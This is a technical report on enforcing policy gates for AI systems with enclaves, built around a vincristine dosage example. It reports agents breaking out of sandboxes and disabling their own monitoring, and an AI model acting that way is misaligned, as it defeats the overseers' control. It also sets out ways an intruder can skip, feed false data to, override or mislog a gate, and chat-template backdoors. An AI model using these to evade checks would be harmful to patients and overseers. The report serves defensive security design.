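# Compliance Gates for AI Systems: Whether Compromised Inference Software Can Defeat Them, and What Hardware Isolation Leaves Exposed

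## What a compliance gate is and how an enclave isolates it

A compliance gate checks an AI system's output or action against a stated policy and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Developers add gates because alignment training and detectors for malicious instructions make misbehavior rarer but don't guarantee against it. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Airlock* that an AI agent's operator should treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce the rules from outside it.

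A gate is software, though, and often runs on the same machine as the model, so an attacker who takes over that machine may take over the gate too. One proposed remedy is to run the gate in an enclave, often called a trusted execution environment in the literature. An enclave is a region of a processor whose memory and execution the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. How well this works depends on what the gate has to do and exactly what the hardware shields.

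### A dosage limit as an example

Sharma (2026) works through a hypothetical clinical case in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, which proposes a design for gates inside enclaves. AI agents recommend doses of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug, for children with cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration then halves the highest permitted dose, from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square meter of body surface, after new signs that the drug damages nerves. Sharma assumes that a hospital system needs 14 days for protocol review, committee approval, software updates and retraining. In that time, 5,000 agents making 100 recommendations an hour would produce 168 million recommendations under the old limit. If 0.03 percent of them exceeded the new limit, there would be 50,400 overdoses. A gate can apply the new limit as soon as the limit arrives, and it permits each proposed order, denies it, or escalates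 it to a human.

Suppose the assistant proposes 1.5 after the cut. A bypass happens when an output or action takes effect without the gate having correctly checked it against the policy in force. Here, a bypass would give the child an overdose. The order might reach the pharmacy by a route that has no gate, someone might have altered the gate to permit everything, or the gate might run exactly as its developers wrote it but with last month's limit.

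### The path of a request

The serving stack is the software that loads a model, feeds it requests, selects its output tokens and returns the result. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes one such stack, an open-source serving program.

A doctor's request first passes through a gateway, which checks who is asking. It then reaches the API server, a process that splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model operates on. A second process, the engine core, decides which requests run next and sends them to worker processes, one for each GPU, which hold the model's weights and do the computing. On a machine with four GPUs, the default setup has six processes.

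Each pass through the model yields a score L_k for every token k in the vocabulary. The serving stack converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token k is exp(L_k) divided by the sum of exp(L_j) over all tokens j. The process repeats until the answer is complete, and the stack then converts the token numbers back into text. An output filter may inspect that text. If the text contains a tool call (a structured request to another program), the agent software carries it out. Here the tool call would go to the pharmacy's ordering system, with the drug, dose and unit as arguments.

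Gates can sit almost anywhere along this path. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents a library for building such checks, lists five places: the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls with their arguments and results, and the model's output. Input and output checks are the most common. Sharma puts the gate at token selection. Before the system draws a token, the gate sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

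These places are far from equivalent for enforcing the vincristine limit. An input gate can check only the doctor's question, before any dose has been generated. A gate at token selection can prevent the number 1.5 from being written, but the order then passes through several programs, any of which could change 0.75 back to 1.5. A gate on the tool call checks the order as the pharmacy will receive it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for AI agents in data centers, calls the tool boundary the most important point of control. It also warns against checking only which tools an agent may use. Its example is a routine command that sets the number of running copies of a service, but shuts the service down if that number is zero. Similarly, placing orders is the assistant's job, and the harm comes from one number in the order.

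A tool-call gate doesn't check text that the assistant only displays. If a doctor reads "1.5" on the screen and types it into the ordering system by hand, there is no tool call to check. A hospital worried about this also needs a gate on the displayed text.

Wherever it sits, the gate has to decide before the action happens. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which applies the idea to coding agents, intercepts each of a program's requests to the operating system and evaluates it before the system carries it out, so a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that reads logs afterwards can flag an overdose, but the pharmacy may already have dispensed it.

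### Three requirements from 1972

Computer security has an old name for a check of this kind. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, took up the problem of users with different security clearances who share one computer, where any of them might be hostile and able to write programs. The report's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. It set three requirements for the mechanism:

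- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough that people can analyze and test it completely.

On the second requirement, Anderson adds that if some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other requirements themselves. The mechanism must be small because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly and that nothing avoids it.

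Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell mainframe of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is itself counted as the reference monitor, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

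Later writers call the second requirement complete mediation, meaning that no output or action can reach the outside except through the gate. This is hard to check. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that builds gates for AI agents into its kernel. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. A rebuilt test that enumerated the paths one by one found 59, of which 43 were mediated, and the paper withdraws the earlier claim. All tool calls were mediated, but six of the unmediated paths were in the interface through which programs call the kernel directly.

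There has been better progress on keeping the gate small. *Agenra* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls, makes its decisions in a small core written in the proof language Lean, and the core's functions carry machine-checked proofs. Users still have to trust the compiler and the software that runs the core. They also have to write the right policy, because a monitor can enforce only the rules it is given. If the hospital never enters the new vincristine limit, even a flawless gate will permit 1.5.

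Anderson's scheme also assumed, among other things, that the hardware works properly and that the computer is physically protected. The Air Force could post a guard, but a gate meant to bind the company that owns the machine has no such protection.

### How an enclave keeps the host out

On an ordinary machine, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program. A hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer, can do the same to every operating system above it. So whoever controls the operating system or hypervisor can tamper with a gate that runs as an ordinary program, whether that is the operator (the party that controls the machine) or an intruder who got in through a flaw in the serving stack.

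An enclave takes this power away from the host, meaning the operating system, hypervisor and firmware outside the enclave on the same machine. Server processors now offer enclaves large enough to hold a whole virtual machine, known as confidential VMs. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX and Arm's is CCA. AMD developed SEV-SNP in stages, which show that two different properties matter.

AMD's first step was SEV, a 2016 technology that encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, according to the company's white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020). The key sits in hardware registers that software cannot read, so a hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets only encrypted bytes. In 2017 AMD extended the encryption to the contents of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine hands control back to the hypervisor. This gives confidentiality, meaning the host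 cannot learn what is inside the virtual machine.

Integrity means that the host cannot change the enclave's contents without detection, and encryption alone does not provide it. A host without the key can still overwrite encrypted memory with junk. It can also save a copy of an encrypted page and restore it later, which AMD calls a replay attack. Suppose the host copies a page containing the gate's limit of 1.5, then restores the copy after the limit drops to 0.75. The page decrypts correctly and the gate permits 1.5 again, although the host never read the page's contents.

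AMD responded with SEV-SNP, which arrived with its 2021 processors, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview*. Under SEV-SNP, a virtual machine that reads one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor keeps a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory, and it refuses writes by anyone else. Reads by the hypervisor need no such check because they return only encrypted bytes. The table also records the address at which the virtual machine expects to find each page, so the host cannot make two of the machine's pages share one piece of physical memory. The virtual machine must also validate each new page with a special instruction before using it, which prevents the host from later swapping in a different page unnoticed. Arm gives much of this work to a small piece of trusted firmware that controls the confidential virtual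 machines' page tables, while the host only allocates memory and schedules processor time.

The host keeps two powers under all of these designs. It can reach the memory or devices that all enclave traffic crosses, so the software inside has to encrypt and authenticate that traffic. It can also refuse to run the enclave, which is tolerable for a gate if the system fails closed, meaning that no order goes out while the gate is down. Sharma's design fails closed because an agent halts entirely if it loses contact with the checking authority for longer than a set period, which is 60 seconds in the clinical case. The drawback is that anyone who can cut the connection can stop treatment orders.

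### How an outsider checks what is running

Shielded memory is of little use if the operator can load a different program into it. Attestation addresses this. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, that an enclave with a given measurement is running, and a measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded into the enclave. The party that checks the statement is the verifier, which in the hospital example could be a regulator or the pharmacy's ordering system. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) lay out the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*, an account of testing a private AI model with private questions inside an enclave:

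1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh memory key. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next layer before passing control to it, and these hashes make up the measurement.
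3. The enclave generates a temporary key pair of its own.
4. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's temporary public key.
5. The verifier checks the report and only then sends data or accepts results.

Each check in the last step blocks a particular fraud. The verifier follows the chain of signatures back to the manufacturer because the operator could otherwise write a report and sign it with its own key. It looks for its nonce because the operator could otherwise present an old but genuine report. It compares the measurement with the one it expects because a genuine enclave can run a gate that permits everything, and the hardware will still sign the report.

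Without the temporary key, the operator could run the proper gate in an enclave, forward that enclave's valid report, and conduct the conversation from another machine. Because the signed report includes the public key, the verifier can set up an encrypted session that only the attested enclave can complete. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes using the same binding to release a model's weights. A key server checks the report, then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that enclave can read it.

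The verifier also needs to know which measurement to expect, because a hash alone does not reveal what the program does. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and so an identical hash. This does not work for the processor's own firmware, which is closed. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that firmware, though it can reject versions older than one it chooses. A measurement also describes software only as it was loaded, so it does not prove that the software has stayed uncompromised since.

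### Bringing in the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. NVIDIA publishes few details about how its H100 GPU joins an enclave, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting traffic between the GPU's components. The GPU cannot form a confidential system by itself. It has to work with a confidential VM that runs on the main processor, and the host assigns the GPU to that VM.

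At startup the GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware. The driver inside the confidential VM then performs a handshake with the GPU System Processor, which initializes the GPU and manages its resources, to establish a shared secret from which all the session keys derive. After that, the VM encrypts code and data before placing them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them across the PCIe bus, which the design treats as untrusted, and decrypts them. The GPU also produces its own attestation report, signed with a key that traces back to an identity fused into the silicon. On the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks the CPU's report together with the GPU's, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both pass.

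*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that Blackwell chips encrypt both. A gap remains in machines where several customers share the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer on such a machine can verify the confidential VM and the GPU's mode, but cannot yet obtain attestation for the host software that configures the switches or for the routes it sets up.

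Some gates don't need a GPU inside the enclave. Comparing a dose with 0.75 takes a few processor instructions, and in Sharma's design the GPU stays outside the enclave and only supplies scores. A hostile host could tamper with those scores and turn a recommended 0.5 into 0.7. The gate would correctly permit the order because 0.7 is within the limit. The GPU has to be inside when the gate uses a large model to make its judgments, or when the verifier wants assurance about the model as well as the gate.

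### What the gate needs from the enclave

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. An enclave removes the host from it, but what is left can still be large. Abdollahi and colleagues, who run the gate in its own confidential VM, include the hardware, the platform firmware, and the gate VM's kernel, policy engines, device software and audit service. If the serving stack shares a confidential VM with the gate, it is also part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for operators of confidential VMs with GPUs, states that the technology does not protect against vulnerable inference code inside the VM. It also excludes side channels (leaks through timing and similar physical effects) and physical attack. Of Anderson's requirements, an enclave helps a great deal with preventing tampering from the host, but it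 does not make the gate any smaller.

The enclave also does not ensure that the gate is always invoked, because enclaves are meant to protect secrets. AMD's white paper describes cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud's administrator. Trask and colleagues present the enclave as an answer to an untrustworthy compute provider, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic aim to keep users' data and model weights confidential. The vincristine limit is not secret, and the gate works as long as nobody can change the limit and no order can bypass the gate.

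Current confidential VMs provide integrity, within the limits of the hardware, but the designer has to ensure that the gate alone controls the exit. In *Airlock* the agent's VM has no network or storage device of its own, only two channels to the gate's VM, and trusted firmware prevents the host from connecting it to anything else. The hospital could also enforce this at the pharmacy's end, by having the pharmacy's system accept orders only over a session bound to the gate's attestation report. The gate would then have to keep the session key secret. Abdollahi and colleagues similarly keep the agent's credentials in the gate's VM, so an agent that found another route to the network would not have them.

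## How inference software is compromised, and what happens to a gate that runs beside it

The simplest way to add a gate is to put it inside the serving stack, as a function the program calls before it returns an answer. This requires no second machine and adds almost no delay. In the hospital example, a few lines of code in the program that runs the assistant could compare every proposed dose of vincristine with the limit of 0.75 milligrams per square meter. Whether an adversary can defeat this gate depends mostly on what they already control.

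### Five adversaries

- An outside user controls only what they send: text, images, links to media. In the hospital this means anyone with an account on the assistant, or anyone on the network if the server asks for no login.
- The author of a malicious model file controls a file that the operator will download and load. They need no access to the hospital and may not even know that it uses their file.
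- An intruder in the serving process already runs code of their own inside the program, with its memory and its permissions.
- A dishonest operator controls the machine. It chooses the software, can edit or restart it at will, and usually has the hardware within reach.
- The model itself, when it acts as an agent, controls the tokens it outputs and whatever its tools let it do. For a coding agent that can include changing the software around it.

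An adversary can move between these positions. An outside user can become an intruder by exploiting the right flaw, and the author of a model file can become one if loading the file runs hidden code. A dishonest operator doesn't need a flaw, because it can install a version of the program without the gate.

The model belongs on the list because models have already broken restrictions without being asked to. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (Radway, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a prototype model was assigned to train a smaller model as fast as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's rules named an external server. The model followed the benchmark's rules and broke out of its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) to reach the external server. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked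 themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 report that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine engineering work, one by silencing the alerts and the other by removing the monitor.

An agent that can edit the gate's code can defeat the gate without exploiting a flaw in the serving stack. Radway and colleagues demonstrated that a model without such access may still be able to use its output alone to take over the software that runs it.

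### Why serving software is exposed

The software that serves a language model handles a lot of input from untrusted sources. It decodes images and video from users and loads model files that anyone could have published. Each kind of input needs its own parsing code, often from outside libraries, and a mistake in any of that code can let an attacker compromise the software.

Radway and colleagues examined two open-source engines, vLLM and llama.cpp, and found that neither confines itself. Both leave it to the operator to run them in a container or virtual machine, limit their network access and restrict which system calls they can make. If the operator skips this, an intruder in the engine can use everything the engine's account can reach.

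Most projects also depend on one serving framework. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) examined how open-source projects use five such frameworks, including vLLM and SGLang, and found that few projects combine several. A flaw in a project's framework will therefore usually affect everything the project serves.

The flaws below all allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker elsewhere run code of their choice on the server. The attacker could be an outside user or someone who wrote a model file, and their code would run inside the serving process. Each flaw has a number in the CVE Program's public catalog and a severity score from 0 to 10.

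### Two flaws in vLLM

An outside user could exploit CVE-2026-22778 by sending the server a link to a media file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that vLLM would fetch and decode the file automatically, and that a memory error in the video decoder could then let the attacker run commands. Operating systems make such errors hard to exploit by placing a program's data at random addresses, but a second flaw in vLLM revealed an address in an error message. According to the CVE Program's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), this cut the number of guesses an attacker would need from 4 billion to about 8.

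The CVE Program gives the flaw a severity of 9.8. It affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 to just before 0.14.1, which fixed it. Red Hat, which ships vLLM in several products, found no workaround that met its standards, so operators had to update. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack on servers that run a video model, and notes that a default installation requires no login. A hospital assistant that handles only text would probably not have been exposed.

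The decoder came from an outside library and had its own entry in the catalog. A gate inside vLLM therefore depended on video code that was unrelated to doses and that the gate's author had probably never looked at.

According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, CVE-2026-41523 let an attacker run code on any vLLM server that loaded a malicious model the attacker had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The attack worked only if the operator ran Python in optimized mode. vLLM's developers had written the relevant security check as an assert statement, which stops the program when a condition is false. Programmers mostly use these statements to catch their own mistakes, and Python skips them in optimized mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5. The flaw affects all versions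 before 0.22.0, which fixes it.

A gate could have the same flaw. A dosage limit written as an assert statement would disappear in the same way, though a reviewer would still see it in the source code.

### Two flaws in SGLang

CVE-2026-5760 can also be exploited through a model file, in this case through the chat template. A chat template is a short program, packaged with the model, that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. SGLang, another open-source serving framework, has a feature that ranks documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in April 2026 that this feature ran the template without a sandbox. A malicious template could therefore do anything on the server that SGLang could do.

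The remedy was to run templates in a sandbox that blocks such code. SGLang's maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC when it published its note on April 20, but they merged a fix on April 29. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The Hacker News reports that the same kind of flaw appeared in llama-cpp-python in 2024 and in vLLM in 2025.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives this SGLang flaw a score of 9.8, against 7.5 for the vLLM flaw that also needs a malicious model file. The scores differ partly because the vLLM score takes into account that someone has to load the file and the SGLang score doesn't, although in CERT/CC's description of the SGLang flaw the victim downloads and loads it. The vLLM flaw also needs an unusual setting, so it is probably less dangerous, but by less than the scores suggest.

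A sandbox stops a template from running arbitrary code, but the template can still add malicious instructions to the prompt. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that a tampered template can change a model's behavior without any change to its weights, in tests across eighteen models and four serving engines. An input gate that checks the doctor's message would miss this, because the template inserts its instructions after the check. A gate on the tool call would still deny a dose of 1.5, provided that nobody has taken over the gate's process.

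CVE-2026-7304 was in the part of SGLang where a gate on token selection would go. Sharma's gate works at this point by changing the tokens' scores, called logits. SGLang has an optional feature called a custom logit processor. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* explains that it lets a client send code for adjusting the scores along with a request, so that users can change how the server picks tokens without reinstalling anything. The server ran this code without checking where it came from or what it did.

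The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.8. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) records that the center notified the project on April 2 and had received neither a reply nor a patch when it published on May 18. On July 1, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-535* (2026) still listed every version from 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12 as affected and no version as fixed. CERT/CC advised operators to keep the server away from untrusted networks. Leaving the option off also removes this particular vulnerability.

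Sources differ on which servers were open to attack. CERT/CC names SGLang's multimodal generation mode as a condition for the attack. Antiproof, a security group that published its own account of the flaw, lists only the logit processor option and access to the server. It also says SGLang's documentation recommended the option for two popular model families, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. If Antiproof is right, some operators of ordinary text models were vulnerable because they had followed the documentation.

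An operator who used this feature to attach a dosage gate would have had to enable the same option that let intruders in. The feature also has a problem that no patch will remove, because the code travels with the request and a client that can reach the server directly can leave the gate's code out. Installing the gate's code on the server avoids both problems, but the gate still shares a process with the rest of the engine.

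On July 16, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a flaw much like CVE-2026-7304 in another optional part of the program. CERT/CC published six more on July 30, bringing the total since April to eleven flaws in four notes. Seven allow remote code execution, and none of the eleven had a patch at publication. The maintainers have started to replace the data format behind several of them. Until they finish, it would be unwise to assume these eleven are the only flaws.

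### Whether attackers use such flaws

A published flaw shows that a takeover is possible, but not that one has happened. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds an assessment of known exploitation to entries in the CVE catalog. It recorded no known exploitation for CVE-2026-22778 or CVE-2026-7304, and a public demonstration for CVE-2026-5760. But it made all three assessments within a day of publication, so they reveal little about what attackers did later.

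Inference engines have flaws, but there are few public records of intruders inside them. There is better evidence that attackers look for exposed servers. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites decoy servers run by Pillar Security, which drew about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. Those attackers sold the access they gained, but using somebody else's model doesn't require control of the serving process. Attackers have gone further with other parts of the stack. Lee also mentions a group that planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway library, in March 2026.

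Whether a gate's designer can rule out another break-in matters more than how many have already happened. Anderson required a mechanism small enough to analyze completely, and a serving engine that decodes video, runs templates and accepts code from clients is far too large for that.

### What an intruder can do to a gate in the same process

Operating systems normally prevent one process from reading or changing another's memory, but they don't separate code running within the same process. Any code there can read and overwrite the data of any other code, and in a language like Python it can replace whole functions while the program runs. If the gate runs in the serving process, an intruder in that process can therefore change it about as freely as its developers can.

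For the gate to work, the program has to call it, give it the real order, obey its verdict and record what happened. An intruder can interfere with each of these steps.

A compromised program can skip the gate, because the gate runs only when another part of the program calls it. For example, an intruder can use the program's credentials to send an order straight to a pharmacy. The gate's code remains intact, so an inspector who compared it with the original would find nothing wrong.

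The program can also give the gate different data from what it sends to the pharmacy. In the simplest case, the gate checks an order for 0.75 and the pharmacy receives one for 1.5. The intruder can also leave the order alone and falsify other data the gate needs to interpret it. Suppose the assistant orders 1.2 milligrams for a child with a body surface area of 0.8 square meters. That is 1.5 milligrams per square meter, twice the limit. If the intruder gives the gate a figure of 1.6 square meters, the gate calculates 0.75 and permits the order. Supplying last month's limit has the same effect. Giving the gate wrong data is harder to notice than skipping it, because the gate still runs as often as it should and its results are correct for the data it received.

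An intruder can also override the gate after it has run, because its result is a value in memory that the intruder can change from "deny" to "permit" before the rest of the program reads it. A gate at token selection has the same weakness. An intruder can restore a forbidden token's original score before the program samples a token, or write the forbidden token into the answer without sampling.

Finally, the program can hide an overdose by misreporting the result in the log. After sending an order for 1.5, the intruder can record that the gate checked an order for 0.75 and permitted it. The intruder can't change log entries that left the machine before the break-in, but controls what is logged afterward. The hospital could still catch the fraud by comparing the gate's log with the pharmacy's record of the orders it received, since the intruder doesn't control the pharmacy's system.

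Signatures help only if the gate has a separate place to keep its secret key and decide what to sign. The gate could sign each order it permits, and the pharmacy could reject any order without a valid signature. An intruder who skipped the gate would then have no signature to send, and one who changed an order after the check would invalidate its signature. But if the gate shares a process with the inference software, the intruder can read the key from memory and sign anything. Even if a separate chip holds the key and prevents copying, the intruder can ask the chip to sign an order for 1.5 in the gate's name.

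### When the gate runs in a neighboring process

Serving stacks often consist of several processes, so an intruder may break into one while the gate runs in another. In that case, whether the gate still works depends on the order in which the processes handle the output.

In the version of vLLM that Radway and colleagues examined in August 2026, the API server decodes users' media and turns the model's output tokens back into text. An intruder who got in through the media code would therefore be in the process that sends out the answer, and could change the dose after a gate at token selection had checked it. llama.cpp runs its whole server as a single process, so an intruder who got into any part of it would also be in the process that sends out the answer.

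Placing the gate after the engine works better. Radway and colleagues describe a typical deployment in which a separate program, the harness, receives the model's output, recognizes tool calls and checks them against a policy before contacting any tool. The harness runs in its own container, and the engine can't open outside network connections. An intruder in the engine can forge any request from the model, but the harness still checks it. To bypass that check, the intruder would need a second flaw, either in the harness or in the containers.

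This improves protection against outside users and malicious model files, but not against a dishonest operator, who controls the operating system under both containers and can access either one.

If the operator puts the gate and the serving stack in the same enclave, the hardware keeps the host out, and attestation lets the pharmacy or a regulator refuse to deal with an altered gate. But a link to a malicious video still arrives as ordinary input, and so does a malicious model file unless the verifier checks which file the enclave loads. Once the hidden code runs, the intruder is inside the enclave and can interfere with the gate in all the ways described above. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the measurement is taken at loading. Designers who want protection from both the operator and the intruder therefore give the gate its own confidential VM.

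### What a gate in the serving process is still good for

A gate that shares a process with the serving stack works only against adversaries who have not gained access to that process. In practice, that is enough for most failures. The 50,400 overdoses in Sharma's calculation involve no attacker, only assistants that keep using an outdated limit. A few lines of code in the serving process would stop all of them, as long as someone has entered the new limit and every order passes through the gate.

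It also covers people who attack the model rather than the software. For example, a user may persuade the assistant to propose 1.5 by telling it a false story about a research protocol. The story has no effect on the gate, which compares two numbers. To defeat the gate, the user would need a flaw in the software and a way to exploit it before the operator installs the fix, which is far beyond what most users can do or would try.

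Lee gives further reasons to put defenses on the serving side. Changing a model's behavior requires expensive retraining, whereas an operator can change a filter or a request limit at any time. The same limit also works with any model. And all traffic passes through the serving platform, so patterns across many accounts can be detected there that no single conversation would reveal.

This is less reassuring when the policy calls for judgment. A filter for dangerous medical advice has to interpret language, so a user who never touches the serving process can still look for wording that the filter misclassifies. It can also be hard to measure how well such a filter works. Lee trained a detector to find malicious sessions in simulated traffic and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the incomplete and delayed labels that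 a real safety team would have. Because the traffic was simulated, these figures don't predict how any real filter would perform, but an operator with only its own records could clearly misjudge a good filter.

An operator can make the gate's process harder to reach by installing updates promptly, switching off optional features, loading model files only from trusted sources, and letting only its own gateway contact the engine. These measures would have blocked most of the routes described above. But the pharmacy or a regulator can't see from outside whether the operator has taken them, and if they distrust the operator itself, the operator can still change the gate and the log whenever it likes.

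## Running the gate in a separate enclave from the model

An intruder in the serving process can change a gate that runs there, and a dishonest operator can change a gate anywhere on an ordinary machine. Moving the gate can put it out of reach of one or both. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft compare three placements for the gate and its workload, which is the agent or serving stack that the gate checks, including its tools and everything it starts. Ordinary host software can separate the two, they can share one confidential VM, or each can have its own. The team built the third option and called it Airlock.

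### Separation by host software

In a conventional sandbox, the agent runs in a container or virtual machine and the gate runs outside it on the same computer. The host's operating system or hypervisor isolates the agent from the gate.

*Kairos* (2026) describes a gate of this kind. The gate treats the model, its tools, its memory and the processes it starts as one unit, and checks only the effects that leave that unit. It therefore doesn't need to determine whether a tool call or a script produced an order for 1.5 milligrams of vincristine. The design guarantees three things, however the agent behaves: every effect passes through the gate, no effect becomes irreversible before the gate releases it, and nobody outside observes an effect that the gate refused.

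The guarantees depend on the gate watching every channel and on the host being trustworthy. *Tracekit Box* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the host. Its agents run in micro-VMs, which are small, quick-starting virtual machines. It allows for an attacker who controls everything inside one, including the kernel, but not the host, the program that signs the records, or the person who approves connections. Since the signing program runs on the host, a dishonest operator could let an overdose through and then sign a record showing nothing wrong.

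The agent may also break out of its virtual machine. The machine needs a disk, a network card and perhaps a display, and software on the host usually imitates these devices and processes whatever the agent sends them. A flaw in that software can let the agent into the host, where the gate is. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber succeeded often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a model with such skills, and that even a display adds code for it to exploit.

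### One confidential VM for both

Putting the agent and the gate in the same confidential VM keeps the host out of both. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, sketches this arrangement. One attested boundary encloses the agent, its memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls. External tools and storage stay outside it. The arrangement suits the threat the survey mainly considers, which is an adversary who controls the infrastructure, such as a compromised cloud provider.

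Isolating a virtual machine as a whole is much less suited to a hostile workload, because the hardware leaves the guest kernel, the operating system inside, to separate the programs there. That kernel has the same power over those programs that a host has on an ordinary machine. An agent that takes over the guest kernel can rewrite the gate, read its signing key and edit its log. In one respect this is worse than an ordinary sandbox, because the agent does not have to break out of a virtual machine to reach the gate.

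The operator can also exploit this weakness, because operators can send requests just as any user can. If the serving stack in the VM has a flaw like the one in vLLM's video decoder, the operator can use it to run code inside the enclave that was meant to keep the operator out, and attestation wouldn't reveal the break-in.

Sharma acknowledges part of this problem. In that design, the model runs outside the enclave, but the logic that keeps the policy up to date and the filter that blocks tokens both run inside it, so an attacker who runs code there compromises both. The design reduces this risk by running only a minimal program in the enclave, with no outside libraries. It also keeps the policy-signing keys elsewhere and uses a separate program to verify the audit records.

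Sharma also argues that a breached gate would fail closed, permitting no actions, because the intruder couldn't forge a policy. That doesn't follow, because an intruder who controls the gate can stop applying the real policy without forging a new one. The outside checks might expose this later, but they wouldn't stop the first overdose. Sharma leaves the split into separate enclaves to future versions.

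Some hardware allows a compromise, which is to partition the confidential VM itself. AMD's processors can divide a confidential VM into privilege levels, and Abdollahi and colleagues describe an earlier system, Hecate, that uses them. Hecate runs a small trusted hypervisor at the most privileged level and the ordinary operating system beneath it, so the hypervisor can enforce firewall rules even against that operating system. Intel offers similar partitioning for TDX. Both add a boundary inside the confidential VM, where there would otherwise be only the guest kernel.

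### How Airlock separates them

Airlock adapts OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a policy. In OpenShell, a small process called the broker intercepts the agent's network calls and passes them to a supervisor, which allows or blocks them. Airlock leaves the broker in the agent's VM and moves the supervisor into a second confidential VM. The gate consists of the supervisor and the services around it.

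When the two VMs start, each gives the machine's trusted firmware a policy that names the other by its measurement. The firmware checks that the policies agree and that the measurements match its own records. It then gives the pair a region of memory that nothing else can access, and removes any memory the agent's VM shared with the host. Neither VM can change its policy afterward. The firmware also includes the policy in the gate's attestation report, so a verifier can check that the gate is connected to the right agent and that the agent shares no memory with the host.

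To open a network connection, the agent must send a request through this shared memory. The gate checks the destination and type of request against its network policy, opens allowed connections from its own network card, and relays the data. An agent that takes over the broker can forge requests but gains nothing, because the gate already treats every request as untrusted. The gate also refuses incoming connections from the agent's VM, so only the gate can start a connection between the two.

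In Airlock, the agent's VM has no disk either. Its entire file system is on the gate's side, where a file server checks every request, including those from the agent's kernel, against a list of paths the agent may read or write. OpenShell normally enforces such rules inside the sandbox, where an agent that controls the kernel could switch them off.

The gate also keeps the passwords and access tokens. It gives the agent fake ones and replaces them with the real ones only in requests to approved services. The team acknowledges that a service could still reveal the real credential by repeating a request in its reply.

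The last component is a ledger. The gate records the policies it loads, its decisions about files, and every connection the agent opens. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so changing a record later would break the chain of hashes. The gate sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the machine that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. File accesses go ahead immediately, and their records reach the service within about two seconds. A new HTTPS connection has to wait until the service has stored its record, because nobody can undo a connection. When nothing is happening, the gate still sends a record every ten seconds, so that a verifier can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

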